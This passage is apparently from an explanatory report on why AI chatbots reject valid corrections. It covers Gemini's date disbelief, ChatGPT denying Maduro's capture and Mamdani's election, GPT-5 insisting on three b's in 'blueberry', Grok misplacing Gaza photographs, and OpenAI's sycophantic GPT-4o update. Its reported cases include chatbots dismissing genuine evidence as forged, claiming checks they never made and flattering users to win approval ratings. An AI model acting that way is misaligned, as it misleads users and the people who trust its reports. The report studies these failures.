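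Gemini's reasoning suggests that its suspicion usually follows a conflict with its training data. In Kaufman's examples, the model first notices a date or name that does not fit that data, then explains it as satire or a test. In the 2025 forum thread, a user told Gemini 2.5 that the date was 3 April 2025. The reasoning considered that the user might have mistyped the date, which it rated most likely, sincerely believed the wrong year, been testing the model, or had a computer with the wrong clock setting. It did not list the possibility that the user was right. The reply gave the date as 3 April 2024, "according to my internal system clock".

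Suspicion can prolong the refusal, though it does not seem to start it. A model that has decided the evidence is forged, or that it is being tested, can explain away any further evidence. Gemini can also be stubborn without being suspicious. Another commenter on Kaufman's post described how Gemini listed the errors in a document, then insisted they were still there after the commenter fixed them and pasted in the new version.

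### Training against planted instructions

Another commenter on Kaufman's post wondered whether the disbelief was a side effect of training against *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page or document so that a model will read and obey them. Attackers often try to convince the model of something strange about its situation, so a model that learns to resist them might also learn to distrust strange news.

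The idea is plausible, but it is a guess, as the commenter acknowledged. DeepMind's experiment provides weak evidence against it. The researchers switched between Gemini's and Olmo's responses for different groups of prompts, including a group from a safety dataset that at least one of the two models had refused. Switching the responses for that group increased blackmail in a separate test, but it did not affect date confusion more than the researchers would have expected from the amount of data. A direct test would compare the same model with and without training against planted instructions, and nobody has published one.

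### Google's response and later Gemini models

The article that BusinessGhana carried contains no comment from Google on Karpathy's exchange. Google has since acknowledged the behaviour, mainly in DeepMind posts that list date confusion among the traits that Gemini has after fine-tuning and other models do not. For developers, Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends reminding Gemini 3 Flash that the year is 2026, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts. This warning is about invented scenarios, but a model with old training data can mistake a true report from 2026 for one.

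The 2025 thread shows that the problem predates Gemini 3, and having the correct date did not always help the earlier model either. In another forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, Gemini 2.5 correctly gives the date as 3 April 2025, then objects to a document that describes fires in January 2025 as past events. Bing had made the same kind of mistake about the release of the *Avatar* sequel.

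The habit also continued after Gemini 3. In DeepMind's measurements, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on date confusion than the copies of Gemini 3 Flash trained on its responses. In a quick comparison of open models, a commenter on the June post found that two versions of Gemma, Google's open model family, also doubted dates, though not much more than Alibaba's Qwen did. DeepMind's figures don't cover models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they don't show whether Google has since trained the habit out.

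## ChatGPT denies the capture of Maduro and the election of Mamdani

On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face charges. ChatGPT denied this to people who asked that day, and was still denying it to one user in April. ChatGPT seems mostly to have answered without searching for news, whereas Gemini 3 had found recent news and treated it as simulated.

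### One question on the day of the raid

Hours after the raid, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, the same question, which assumed that Maduro had been captured. The Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) quotes the two wrong answers. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

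Both assistants also explained why the user was supposedly mistaken. Perplexity suggested misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. ChatGPT mentioned sensational headlines, social media, and people confusing sanctions or criminal charges with military action, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Marcus adds that Claude and Google's assistant did not make the same error as ChatGPT and Perplexity.

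Wired's question contained a true premise, but it was not a valid correction because the assistants had not yet made a mistake. Such a question is closely related to a correction, though. An assistant asked why the United States had invaded Norway should reply that it hasn't. A model that does not search has difficulty telling a false premise like that one from a true premise newer than its training data.

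Some users corrected the assistant. Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), an article in a Spanish daily, describes complaints on AI forums that the assistant called news reports, and screenshots offered as proof, fakes or rumours. About 24 hours later, its answers were right. The users' corrections were valid, but the article reproduces no conversations, so the strength of their evidence is unclear. The article also claims that programmers' rules make the assistants doubt sensitive political news, which would be a form of training or instruction to hold firm, but it gives no source for these rules.

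### The knowledge cutoff and the decision to search

Wired described the wrong answers as "expected behavior" for models whose knowledge ends at a cutoff. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. Levante-EMV gives June 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model. The raid happened more than a year after both dates.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, the research centre at Columbia University behind the CJR article, rejected this explanation. On 5 January it put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff was presumably the same both times and can't explain the different answers. The Tow Center concluded that the problem was how ChatGPT decides when to search.

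Assistants don't search for every question, because searching uses computing power and makes the user wait. An automated system uses the question and its context to decide which tools to switch on. Companies do not disclose how these systems work. CJR suggests that such a system might wrongly infer that the training data is sufficient for a question that requires recent web pages. The system could easily make that mistake if it relies on the model's own knowledge, since nothing in data from 2024 indicates that Maduro has lost power.

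The retest was a single query, and OpenAI could have changed something between the two tests. Marcus found that the error seemed to have been patched a couple of hours after he read about it. But a patch that quick would have changed the search system or the instructions, not the training data, so it would support the Tow Center's conclusion. News of the capture was probably already online on 3 January, since two other assistants answered correctly that day.

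The Indian news site Republic World (2026) published a test on the day of the Tow Center's retest. ChatGPT treated the capture as speculative, while Gemini, Perplexity and xAI's Grok confirmed it. The questions differed from Wired's, so the two tests aren't strictly comparable. Still, a fixed cutoff would not explain why ChatGPT gave opposite answers to two testers at about the same time, or why Perplexity had gone from wrong to right.

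Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer gave Wired a different explanation for his company's error, saying its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that Perplexity used less computation on the question and may therefore have relied on old data. The filter that flagged the question may be separate from the model that wrote the answer. If surprising content triggers the filter, Perplexity would use less computation on the questions that most need a search.

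Both accounts can be partly right. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT was wrong when it did not search, and the search system explains why it did not search. Neither explains its confidence, since a model with no data after 2024 could reply that it has no information about January 2026. CJR criticizes this confidence most, because it risks persuading users who have read accurate news that someone has manipulated them.

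### Two users argue with ChatGPT

Two users published longer disputes from April 2026. The writer Abe Gurko describes an argument about the mayor of New York in *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out* (2026), on the newsletter abewontbesilent. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, published on In That Howling Infinite, reproduces an anonymous blogger's argument with the chatbot about the president of Venezuela.

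Neither user names the model version or the search setting. Gurko quotes only a few lines, while the blogger reproduces nearly everything. The blogger's dates don't quite fit together. The post says the blogger argued with ChatGPT about Maduro on 21 April and found Gurko's article a day later, but the copy of that article is dated 28 April. But ChatGPT's replies on the blog contain stray words in Arabic, Armenian, Hindi and other languages within English sentences. Someone inventing the replies would hardly think to add those, so the transcript is probably genuine.

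Both users were surprised because ChatGPT had normally accepted their corrections. Gurko writes that in two years ChatGPT had always corrected itself when it was wrong. As with Bing, the published disputes can't show how often ChatGPT refuses valid corrections.

Gurko was using ChatGPT to edit an article that mentioned Mayor Zohran Mamdani when it objected that the mayor was Eric Adams. Gurko replied that Mamdani had taken office on 1 January and that it was now 22 April, but ChatGPT told him that he was confused and should check his sources. When he swore at it and threatened to check with Claude and Google, it replied, "Do whatever you want."

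In That Howling Infinite's *Diligent chatbot unearths fool's gold* recounts a similar, earlier dispute from March, when the blogger asked ChatGPT about a rumour that Japan had banned Israeli tourists. ChatGPT called the rumour false, partly because the rumour named Sanae Takaichi as prime minister, an office she had held since October 2025. The blogger posted screenshots from the BBC, Bloomberg and the Japanese news agency Kyodo, and ChatGPT dismissed all three as fabricated or altered. It named Takaichi's predecessor, Shigeru Ishiba, as the current prime minister.

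ChatGPT advised the blogger to settle the matter by searching for "Japan prime minister 2026". The blogger pasted in a summary from Google's AI search that named Takaichi. ChatGPT called the summary a textbook case of an AI making things up.

### Six attempts to prove the capture

The argument about Maduro began when ChatGPT mentioned in passing that he was still in charge. The blogger objected, then gave it one piece of evidence after another.

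| What the blogger supplied | ChatGPT's response |
|---|---|
| A list of sources, including CNN, NPR, Al Jazeera and the Congressional Research Service | No consistent record of the event exists, and AI search tools can invent a consensus |
| The text of a BBC article from January | The style is too cinematic, the byline has spacing errors, and foreign reactions are thin |
| The text of an Associated Press (AP) report from April | The story is too neat, and a real one would be easy to find on AP's website |
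| A passage about the raid from Donald Trump's State of the Union address | It exaggerates his way of speaking and matches no verifiable speech |
| The full text of the address | It contains too many momentous events and fits the other documents too well |
| A screenshot of reports that a soldier had won about $400,000 betting on the raid | The betting story is probably real, but the raid behind it needs scrutiny |

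The first list of news organisations was weak evidence because anyone can type their names, so ChatGPT was right to ask for a link or the text of an article. But when the blogger supplied the text, ChatGPT asked for something harder to fake, such as court video, a working AP link or a United Nations transcript. The blogger supplied no links in the published exchange. A link would have helped only if ChatGPT had opened it, and nothing in the transcript suggests it was opening pages.

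Several of ChatGPT's objections don't help show whether a text is genuine. Missing spaces in a byline and a stray "ADVERTISEMENT" are common in text copied from a web page, so they are about as likely in a real article as in a forged one. Gemini 3 had made the same kind of mistake with Karpathy's thumbnails.

The objections also contradict each other. ChatGPT faulted the AP report for being too coherent, saying real events are messier. Later it found it suspicious that Venezuela called the event a kidnapping while the United States called it a successful operation. If both coherence and disagreement count against a document, they can't help separate real documents from forged ones.

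ChatGPT considered the claims in the full speech too momentous to all be true. They included a US operation on Iranian soil and a NATO agreement to spend 5% of GDP on defence, both of which happened in June 2025. If the model's training data ended before then, it would have counted each true statement about later events as another improbable claim, so a longer and more accurate document would have looked more like a forgery than a short one.

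### The argument from missing traces

ChatGPT's objections to individual documents rested on one general argument, which it repeated in nearly every reply. It argued that if the United States had captured a sitting president, there would be nonstop news coverage, emergency sessions at the United Nations, reactions from Russia and China, and movements in the oil market. It said there were none of these, and concluded that the capture had not happened.

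The first step is correct, and the whole argument is strong for someone who follows the news. Such a person might give the capture a 1% chance before checking. They would certainly have seen no coverage by April if it had not happened, and there might be a one-in-a-thousand chance that they would have seen none if it had. Seeing no coverage therefore lowers the probability from 1% to about one in 100,000.

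If a model's training data ends before January 2026 and it has not searched, it will have no coverage of the capture whether or not it happened. The missing coverage is therefore not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 1%. A bigger event would strengthen the news reader's argument, because it is harder to miss, but it would not change the result for the model, whose training data would contain no coverage of an event of any size.

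ChatGPT's second step therefore confuses its own lack of a record, which was real, with the absence of any record, which it could not know about without looking. It nevertheless wrote as if it had looked. In the Takaichi dispute, for example, it stated that the BBC had no record of reporting her appointment.

The argument also meant that no evidence from the blogger could be good enough. ChatGPT objected that none of the documents existed "independently of the chain in which you encountered them". A model that does not search and rejects evidence because it came from the user will reject nearly all evidence of recent events.

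ChatGPT's other point, that a dramatic claim needs stronger evidence, is sound. A US raid to seize a foreign president is rare, so a low starting probability was defensible, although ChatGPT itself listed US indictments of Maduro and a bounty on him, which made a raid less far-fetched. This defence doesn't work for New York, which elects a mayor every four years and was due to do so in November 2025. A model asked in April 2026 should have expected that Adams might no longer be mayor. Yet ChatGPT told the blogger that a Mamdani victory would be one of the most visible political facts on the planet, and rejected it too because of the missing traces.

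ChatGPT reasoned the same way when the blogger asked why the United States had gone quiet about Venezuela. It answered that silence usually means nothing happened. After partly accepting the capture, it attributed the silence to competing crises and to a government moving on once it had what it wanted. Since it could explain the silence whichever conclusion it was defending, the silence can't have supported either one.

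### How the disputes ended

On 21 April, about a month after the argument over Japan began, the blogger posted a screenshot of Takaichi's entry in Time magazine's list of the year's most influential people. ChatGPT corrected itself and said she now appeared to be prime minister. It said the entry was much harder to fake than the earlier material, though a screenshot of Time is no harder to fake than one of the BBC. It also treated the agreement between the sources as evidence for the entry, although in March it had called the same agreement an "illusory consensus" typical of sophisticated misinformation.

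The blogger then had to argue about Maduro. After presenting the betting reports, the blogger accepted ChatGPT's offer to examine the raid properly. ChatGPT's answer cited no new pages and drew on "the material in this conversation". ChatGPT concluded that Maduro was in US custody after some kind of operation, but that the "clean, cinematic" version was not settled. Four replies earlier, it was still calling the same material a sophisticated fabrication.

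ChatGPT did not change its position on Mamdani. When the blogger pasted in Gurko's article, ChatGPT noted that it ended with an objection that Mamdani was not mayor, and attributed the objection to Claude. ChatGPT had written the objection to Gurko itself, so it was treating its own earlier mistake as confirmation from another model.

Gurko's dispute ended with ChatGPT admitting, half-heartedly by his account, that he was right. He then had Claude edit his article about the argument and showed the result to ChatGPT, which told him that Mamdani was not the mayor, that it had been right all along, and that he could not publish the piece. Gurko does not specify whether he did this in the same conversation. If he had started a new one, ChatGPT might have had no record of its concession, and its outdated data would be enough to explain the relapse; otherwise, it abandoned a correct answer that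 was still in the conversation.

On 22 May, the blogger asked whether ChatGPT had changed its mind about Mamdani. It said yes and admitted that it had relied on outdated information and stated it too confidently, but it did not say that Mamdani was mayor. When the blogger said this would not be their last such argument, ChatGPT partly withdrew the correction. It said that it had "overcorrected" and had implied that it had evidence for reversing its position when it did not.

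### Whether the evidence moved ChatGPT

The difference between the two subjects on the blog is the strongest sign that evidence had some effect. ChatGPT saw at least half a dozen documents about Maduro and eventually accepted that he was in custody. It saw only one article about Mamdani and did not accept that he was mayor, although his election was much less surprising. If the documents had no effect, ChatGPT should have accepted Mamdani's election more readily than Maduro's capture.

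Evidence is a weaker explanation for when ChatGPT conceded. The betting reports were no stronger as evidence than the BBC and AP texts, which described the raid directly. In May, ChatGPT changed its answer after a bare question, which is pressure rather than evidence. Gurko describes only his own statements and anger before ChatGPT conceded, and mentions no documents.

Chance could also produce this pattern, because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. If each reply had a 10% chance of conceding regardless of what the user supplied, the chance of at least one concession in ten replies would be about 65%. A persistent user would then usually get a concession, and the last document supplied would appear to be the reason. OpenAI may also have changed the model between March and May. Separating these explanations would take many runs of the same conversation, with and without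 the documents, which neither user attempted.

ChatGPT was more flexible about general principles. When the blogger passed on Claude's criticism that it should update readily on credible corrections, ChatGPT agreed and wrote out what it should have answered: that it was not aware of the event and that a recent event would need checking. In the same reply, it insisted that there was no credible evidence of the capture. It produced similar sample answers about Mamdani in April and May. So a model can agree with a user about how to handle corrections and still not handle the current one that way.

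OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT to resist users' claims. ChatGPT warned the blogger that believing a dramatic claim without scrutiny would be a bigger failure than caution. Training against sycophancy could produce such warnings, but neither account shows that it did. Old training data and the lack of a search are enough to explain the first wrong answer, but not why ChatGPT defended it against so many documents.

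A reader who commented under Gurko's article got the same answer about Adams, but ChatGPT corrected itself when told to search for the latest information. This is only one attempt, but unlike the long arguments, it changed little besides the search. If it is typical, telling the model to look something up works better than pasting evidence into the conversation. Users could then lose an afternoon to a model that holds firm without searching, when a search would take a few seconds.

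### Later in 2026

Assistants that can search still need judgement, because they also accept false reports. In August, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported that several chatbots gave it misinformation when it asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some errors persisted after Full Fact published articles about the claims. The chatbots were answering questions, not disputing corrections from users, but their errors show why a developer might want an assistant to doubt dramatic news. An assistant that believed everything it found would have accepted the capture of Maduro immediately, but it would also have accepted many false reports.

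A dispute in September also raised the question of when an assistant should check its answer. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode defends a wrong letter count, a mistake unrelated to recent events. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode ran on an older model, which could pass questions to a stronger one but had not done so. The user asked why an objection would not trigger that step, and the employee called this a "good point".

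## Disputes that do not turn on recent events: a letter count and a news photograph

In the disputes described so far, the model's knowledge was out of date. If that were the only reason models refuse corrections, they should accept a valid correction about something that never changes, such as the spelling of a word. In August 2025, users argued with GPT-5 about the letters in "blueberry" and with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, about the origin of a news photograph. The photograph was only days old, so outdated knowledge may have contributed to that dispute.

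### GPT-5 finds three b's in "blueberry"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and advertised it as having PhD-level expertise. That day, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2025) asked it how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry" and published screenshots of the conversation. GPT-5 answered three. The correct answer is two, but GPT-5 kept its answer when Healy objected.

In replies quoted in Distractify's *ChatGP-5 Really Insists That There Are Three B's in the Word Blueberry* (2025), GPT-5 placed the b's at positions 1, 5 and 7, although the seventh letter is an r. It spelled the word correctly but described a "double-b moment" in the middle that made the word feel "extra bouncy". Max Woolf (minimaxir, 2025) notes that Healy asked several times and wrote the word in different ways, including as separate letters. GPT-5 said three every time, and none of these accounts mentions it conceding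 the error.

The evidence for this dispute is better than for Bing's, because Healy published the screenshots under his own name and other people got the same wrong answer. But one of Healy's students got the right answer, and so did Distractify's writer a day later.

Woolf asked ten models the question 274 times each. Most gave the right answer every time, but GPT-5 Chat, one of the versions of GPT-5, was often wrong. OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a quick model and a slower reasoning model, with a router that chooses between them. According to Willison, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the router had broken on launch day and made GPT-5 seem less capable. Woolf called GPT-5 Chat directly, so a broken router can't explain its wrong answers. He tested only first answers, so he confirmed the mistake but not whether the model refuses to correct it.

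### How models read words

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into *tokens*, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each one with a number. A language model receives these numbers instead of letters. Developers use different tokenizers, and *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that "antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes nine tokens for Claude but five for Gemini or Grok.

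Dataconomy (2025) shows ChatGPT's tokenizer splitting "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model receives "berry" as a number that doesn't indicate the two r's, so it has to learn about them from its training data, where text about individual letters is rare. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reports a related explanation from earlier research, which is that models get little practice with letters because most tokens are longer than one letter.

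Experiments support this. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked open models how many characters a word has. Without a reasoning mode or worked examples, the models were right for 97.7% of English words that formed a single token, but for only 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. Longer words also have more tokens, so length alone could explain the drop. The researchers therefore compared words with random strings of the same lengths, which tokenizers cut into shorter pieces. Across all their tasks, 25 comparisons showed a clear difference, and the models did better on the random strings in 23 of them. If unfamiliar text were the main difficulty, the models should have done worse on the random strings.

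Tokens may be only part of the explanation. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) describes an experiment in which models received each word one character at a time. They counted no better than before, and sometimes worse.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of small open models to predict how many times a letter occurs in a word. At the word's last token, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, the successive stages of the model's calculation. But the models' own answers were close to random guesses among one, two and three. The final layers shifted probability away from the correct count and towards a habitual answer, which for one Qwen model was nearly always "1".

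The models in this experiment had to answer in a single step and had at most nine billion parameters, so the result may not hold for GPT-5. But it suggests that a model can give a wrong count even when its internal state contains the information needed for the right one.

### Why tokens do not explain the defence

Tokenization helps explain GPT-5's first answer, but Healy then wrote the word as separate letters. A tokenizer would normally turn these into separate tokens, so GPT-5 no longer needed to know which letters a longer token contains. If GPT-5 still could not count the letters, it had trouble counting or using what was in the conversation.

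A model should also be less sure of its count because models are known to struggle with letters. Yank-Jacobs (2026) writes in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that most models in 2024 miscounted letters about half the time. If a model with that record gives its answer a 50% chance of being right, and users object nine times as often to a wrong count as to a right one, the first objection should lower that chance to 10%, even before the user spells out the word.

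In some of the replies that Woolf collected, GPT-5 Chat corrected itself before any user objected. It announced three b's, began listing them, found only two and changed its answer. In other replies, it altered the spelling to fit the count, once by writing "blueberrby". Bing had similarly changed the year to keep its claim about the film. GPT-5 Chat's self-corrections show that a model does not always stick to an earlier wrong statement. But a long dispute contains several such statements, which may make the wrong answer harder to correct.

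Training against sycophancy is another possible cause. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's launch announcement, which called GPT-5 "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. That describes the model's manner, and OpenAI did not say it had trained GPT-5 to defend its answers. ChatGPT also refused valid corrections before GPT-5 existed. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces an August 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT kept saying that "strawberry" has two r's after the user had spelled the word out and counted three. The training that made GPT-5 less agreeable was therefore not necessary for the refusal, though it could have made refusals more common.

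### Grok places a photograph from Gaza in Yemen

On 2 August 2025, Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP photographed Mariam Dawwas, a severely underfed nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Users of the social network X, where people can question Grok publicly, asked it where the picture came from. Grok replied that the picture showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old girl in Yemen, in October 2018. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025), AFP's own report on the dispute, describes what happened next.

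When users challenged the answer, Grok replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." Orsini and Mahieddine do not quote the users' messages, so it is unclear whether the users gave Grok evidence or only pressed it to change its answer. Either way, the reply was wrong, since no reliable source could have placed this photograph in Yemen. Grok eventually admitted the error, but when users asked again the next day, it repeated the claim about Yemen, much as ChatGPT returned to its error about Mamdani.

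Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in technology ethics, told AFP that explaining a mistake to a chatbot does not mean it will give a different answer, because its training data and "alignment" (the training that determines which answers it tends to give) stay the same. This explains the relapse well, especially if the new questions came in conversations that did not contain Grok's admission. It explains the refusal less well, because a model can change its answer based on the text in its context, as Grok did when it admitted the error.

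Outdated knowledge probably contributed to the first answer. Grok's training data could not have included a picture taken a few days earlier, but it could have included older pictures of starving children in Yemen, so without a search the closest match would have been an old one. This makes the case a weaker test than "blueberry". Still, Grok was not rejecting surprising news, because many people were already warning of famine in Gaza and a photograph of a starving child there should not have seemed unlikely.

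Diesbach also said that Grok had strong biases in line with Musk's politics. Those biases could affect how Grok handles a dispute about Gaza, but they are less likely to have caused this mistake, because Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral AI, also answered Yemen when AFP asked it about the photograph. Mistral trains Le Chat partly on AFP's articles.

### People who believed Grok

Grok's first answer spread widely, and some people used it to accuse Aymeric Caron of spreading disinformation. Caron, a left-wing French MP, had posted the photograph. Grok had previously misidentified another of al-Qattaa's photographs, taken in July, as an image from Yemen in 2016, and users had accused the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation for publishing it.

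The same thing happened with pictures by other photographers. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) reports that Grok's replies under a US senator's post were the source of a claim that photographs of a malnourished child were from Yemen in 2016. An Associated Press photographer had taken them in Gaza in July 2025. DW, the German broadcaster, found that Grok had misidentified a picture of a Gazan girl begging for food as one from Iraq in 2014. *Incorrect Grok answers amid Gaza devastation show risks of blindly trusting AI* (Combs, 2025) uses the reaction to a photograph posted by Senator Bernie Sanders as an example of how quickly such mistakes spread.

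In the other disputes, a refusal mainly harmed the user who was arguing with the model. Here, people who relied on Grok passed on a falsehood, and people who had posted a genuine photograph had to defend themselves. Grok's later correction could not undo this, because it would never reach many of the people who had seen the first answer.

### What each user could offer as proof

Healy could prove the letter count within the conversation, because anyone can count the b's in a spelled-out word without trusting the user, searching the web or knowing the date. A user could misspell a word to trick a model, but GPT-5 had spelled "blueberry" correctly itself. The suspicions of forged articles in the Gemini and ChatGPT cases therefore had no equivalent here.

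The users who corrected Grok could have offered AFP's caption for the photograph. The caption, by Al-Qattaa (2025) on Getty Images, gives the names of the girl and her mother, the district of Gaza City and the date. Typed out, it would have been weak evidence, like the list of news organisations that the blogger gave ChatGPT. A link to Getty's site would have been much stronger evidence if Grok had opened it.

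Grok could also have looked for the source itself. *Fact-Check Dispatch*, from the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight, describes how journalists at the Belgian broadcaster VRT checked a similar claim about another photograph by al-Qattaa. They found the child's name, the refugee camp and the date, 23 July 2025, with a simple Google search. Grok had some reason to doubt a user's unsupported word, but its own first answer had no better support.

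A developer could defend some refusals as sensible caution about claims the model cannot check. That defence applies to part of the argument about the photograph but not to the one about "blueberry".

### Whether models still make these errors

Models still miscount letters, though less often than in 2024. In August 2025, Woolf asked his ten models 100 times each how many r's are in "strawberry", and all but Gemini 2.5 Flash were right every time. He suspected that developers had added this famous question to the training data. In December, Dataconomy reported that GPT-5.2 still found only two r's in the word, so success with one model version and wording does not guarantee success with another.

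On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official X account announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry", but users soon found that it failed on "cranberry" (TechRadar, 2026). This would be expected if OpenAI had fixed the answer to one question rather than the underlying weakness. In June, Yank-Jacobs described Google's search summaries finding p's in "Google".

Larger models and reasoning help, but not with every task. In tests that Larni and colleagues published in October 2026, the largest Qwen3.5 model gave the right word length 95.8% of the time after seeing four worked examples, against 69.8% for the smallest. The best of their eight models was right only 6.75% of the time at copying a passage from a long text, given the positions of the passage's first and last characters. A reasoning mode lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%. These tests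 covered only open models and first answers, so they don't show how the leading commercial models respond to a correction. ChatGPT's voice mode was still defending a wrong letter count in September 2026.

Errors about images have also continued. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes how, in March, Grok repeatedly insisted that a genuine photograph of a fire in Glasgow was AI-generated. Grok later apologised for misidentifying a video of the same fire. Chandra's *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (2026) reports that in the same month Grok gave three conflicting origins for a video of an attack on an Iranian school, including a 2014 attack in Pakistan. The conflicting answers suggest that Grok's confidence did not come from having found a source.

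In August 2026, Full Fact reported chatbot errors that included misinformation about AI-generated images. In September, Grok repeatedly defended an altered photograph of Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping as authentic. According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the photograph, while Microsoft's Copilot answered that there was not enough evidence to decide.

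## What developers tell models to do when a user contradicts them

Developers avoid training models to give way whenever a user objects. This would be the simplest way to stop a model from defending a wrong date or letter count, but users are often wrong too, and the model would confirm their mistakes. Current models already let many false statements pass. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes a test in which seven models, including GPT-5.5, answered users who mentioned a false statement while asking for something else, such as study material for an exam. Only 65.3% of the responses contained any pushback. In 29.4%, the models mixed pushback with praise or agreement, and a study with 300 people suggests that such ambiguous answers may leave readers believing the false statement.

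Firmness matters most when a false belief is dangerous. In October 2025, OpenAI extended its rules on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. But a user with a delusion may insist as firmly as the blogger who told ChatGPT about Maduro's capture, and a model that cannot check either claim must judge them largely by how plausible they sound.

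### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, not firm enough with users. Users complained that the model praised almost any idea and supported outright delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Two days after the rollout, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

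OpenAI trains such updates partly with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, published in July 2025, explains that a model trained for approval can learn to exploit the quirks of the people who rate it instead of improving its answers.

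OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went with the users' reactions. It later admitted this was the wrong decision.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to refine its training and system prompts "to explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy". In a second post a few days later, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

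Neither post mentions the opposite failure, in which a model refuses valid corrections. If the new tests check only for caving, a model as rigid as the one Lee produced by accident would pass them. Giving less weight to user ratings could also weaken a useful signal. Users have reason to press thumbs-down when ChatGPT refuses a valid correction, but also when they dislike being told the truth, and the ratings don't distinguish the two. Restoring the old version presumably reduced sycophancy but also removed the fresher data, leaving ChatGPT less up to date.

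### Where in training sycophancy arises

OpenAI partly blamed user ratings, and many researchers have blamed training on human preferences more generally. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this idea on three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The models went through pre-training on a large body of text, then supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, which favours the better-liked of two responses. Two of them also went through a later stage that rewards answers a program can check.

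The table gives sycophancy scores from three tests, averaged over the three models.

| Test | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer after rebuttals | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with an opinion the user has stated | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

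Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Agreement with opinions and flattering advice increased mostly during supervised fine-tuning. Models abandoned right answers most often before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning reduced this. In the test for abandoning right answers, the rebuttals escalated from simple disagreement to claims of authority, then reasons, and finally citations. The score therefore doesn't measure only caving, since a model that changes its answer after reading a citation may be responding to what looks like evidence.

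OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after preference training, during the stage that rewards checkable answers. This is one of the largest later increases, and it cannot come from human preferences. Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal state that goes with sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. For every model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were all from supervised fine-tuning, though the researchers caution that this does not prove the data caused the behaviour.

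These results from open models are compatible with OpenAI's account because they show where sycophancy usually comes from, while OpenAI was explaining why one update made an existing model more sycophantic. The open models also weren't trained on user ratings from ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time.

In experiments on Gemini, Google DeepMind had also traced the model's disbelief in recent dates to supervised fine-tuning. The examples a developer chooses for that stage may therefore affect how readily a model agrees and how readily it accepts news. Editing those examples to reduce agreement could change how the model treats valid corrections, so the measured effects of training for firmness matter.

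### OpenAI's rules on changing a stated view

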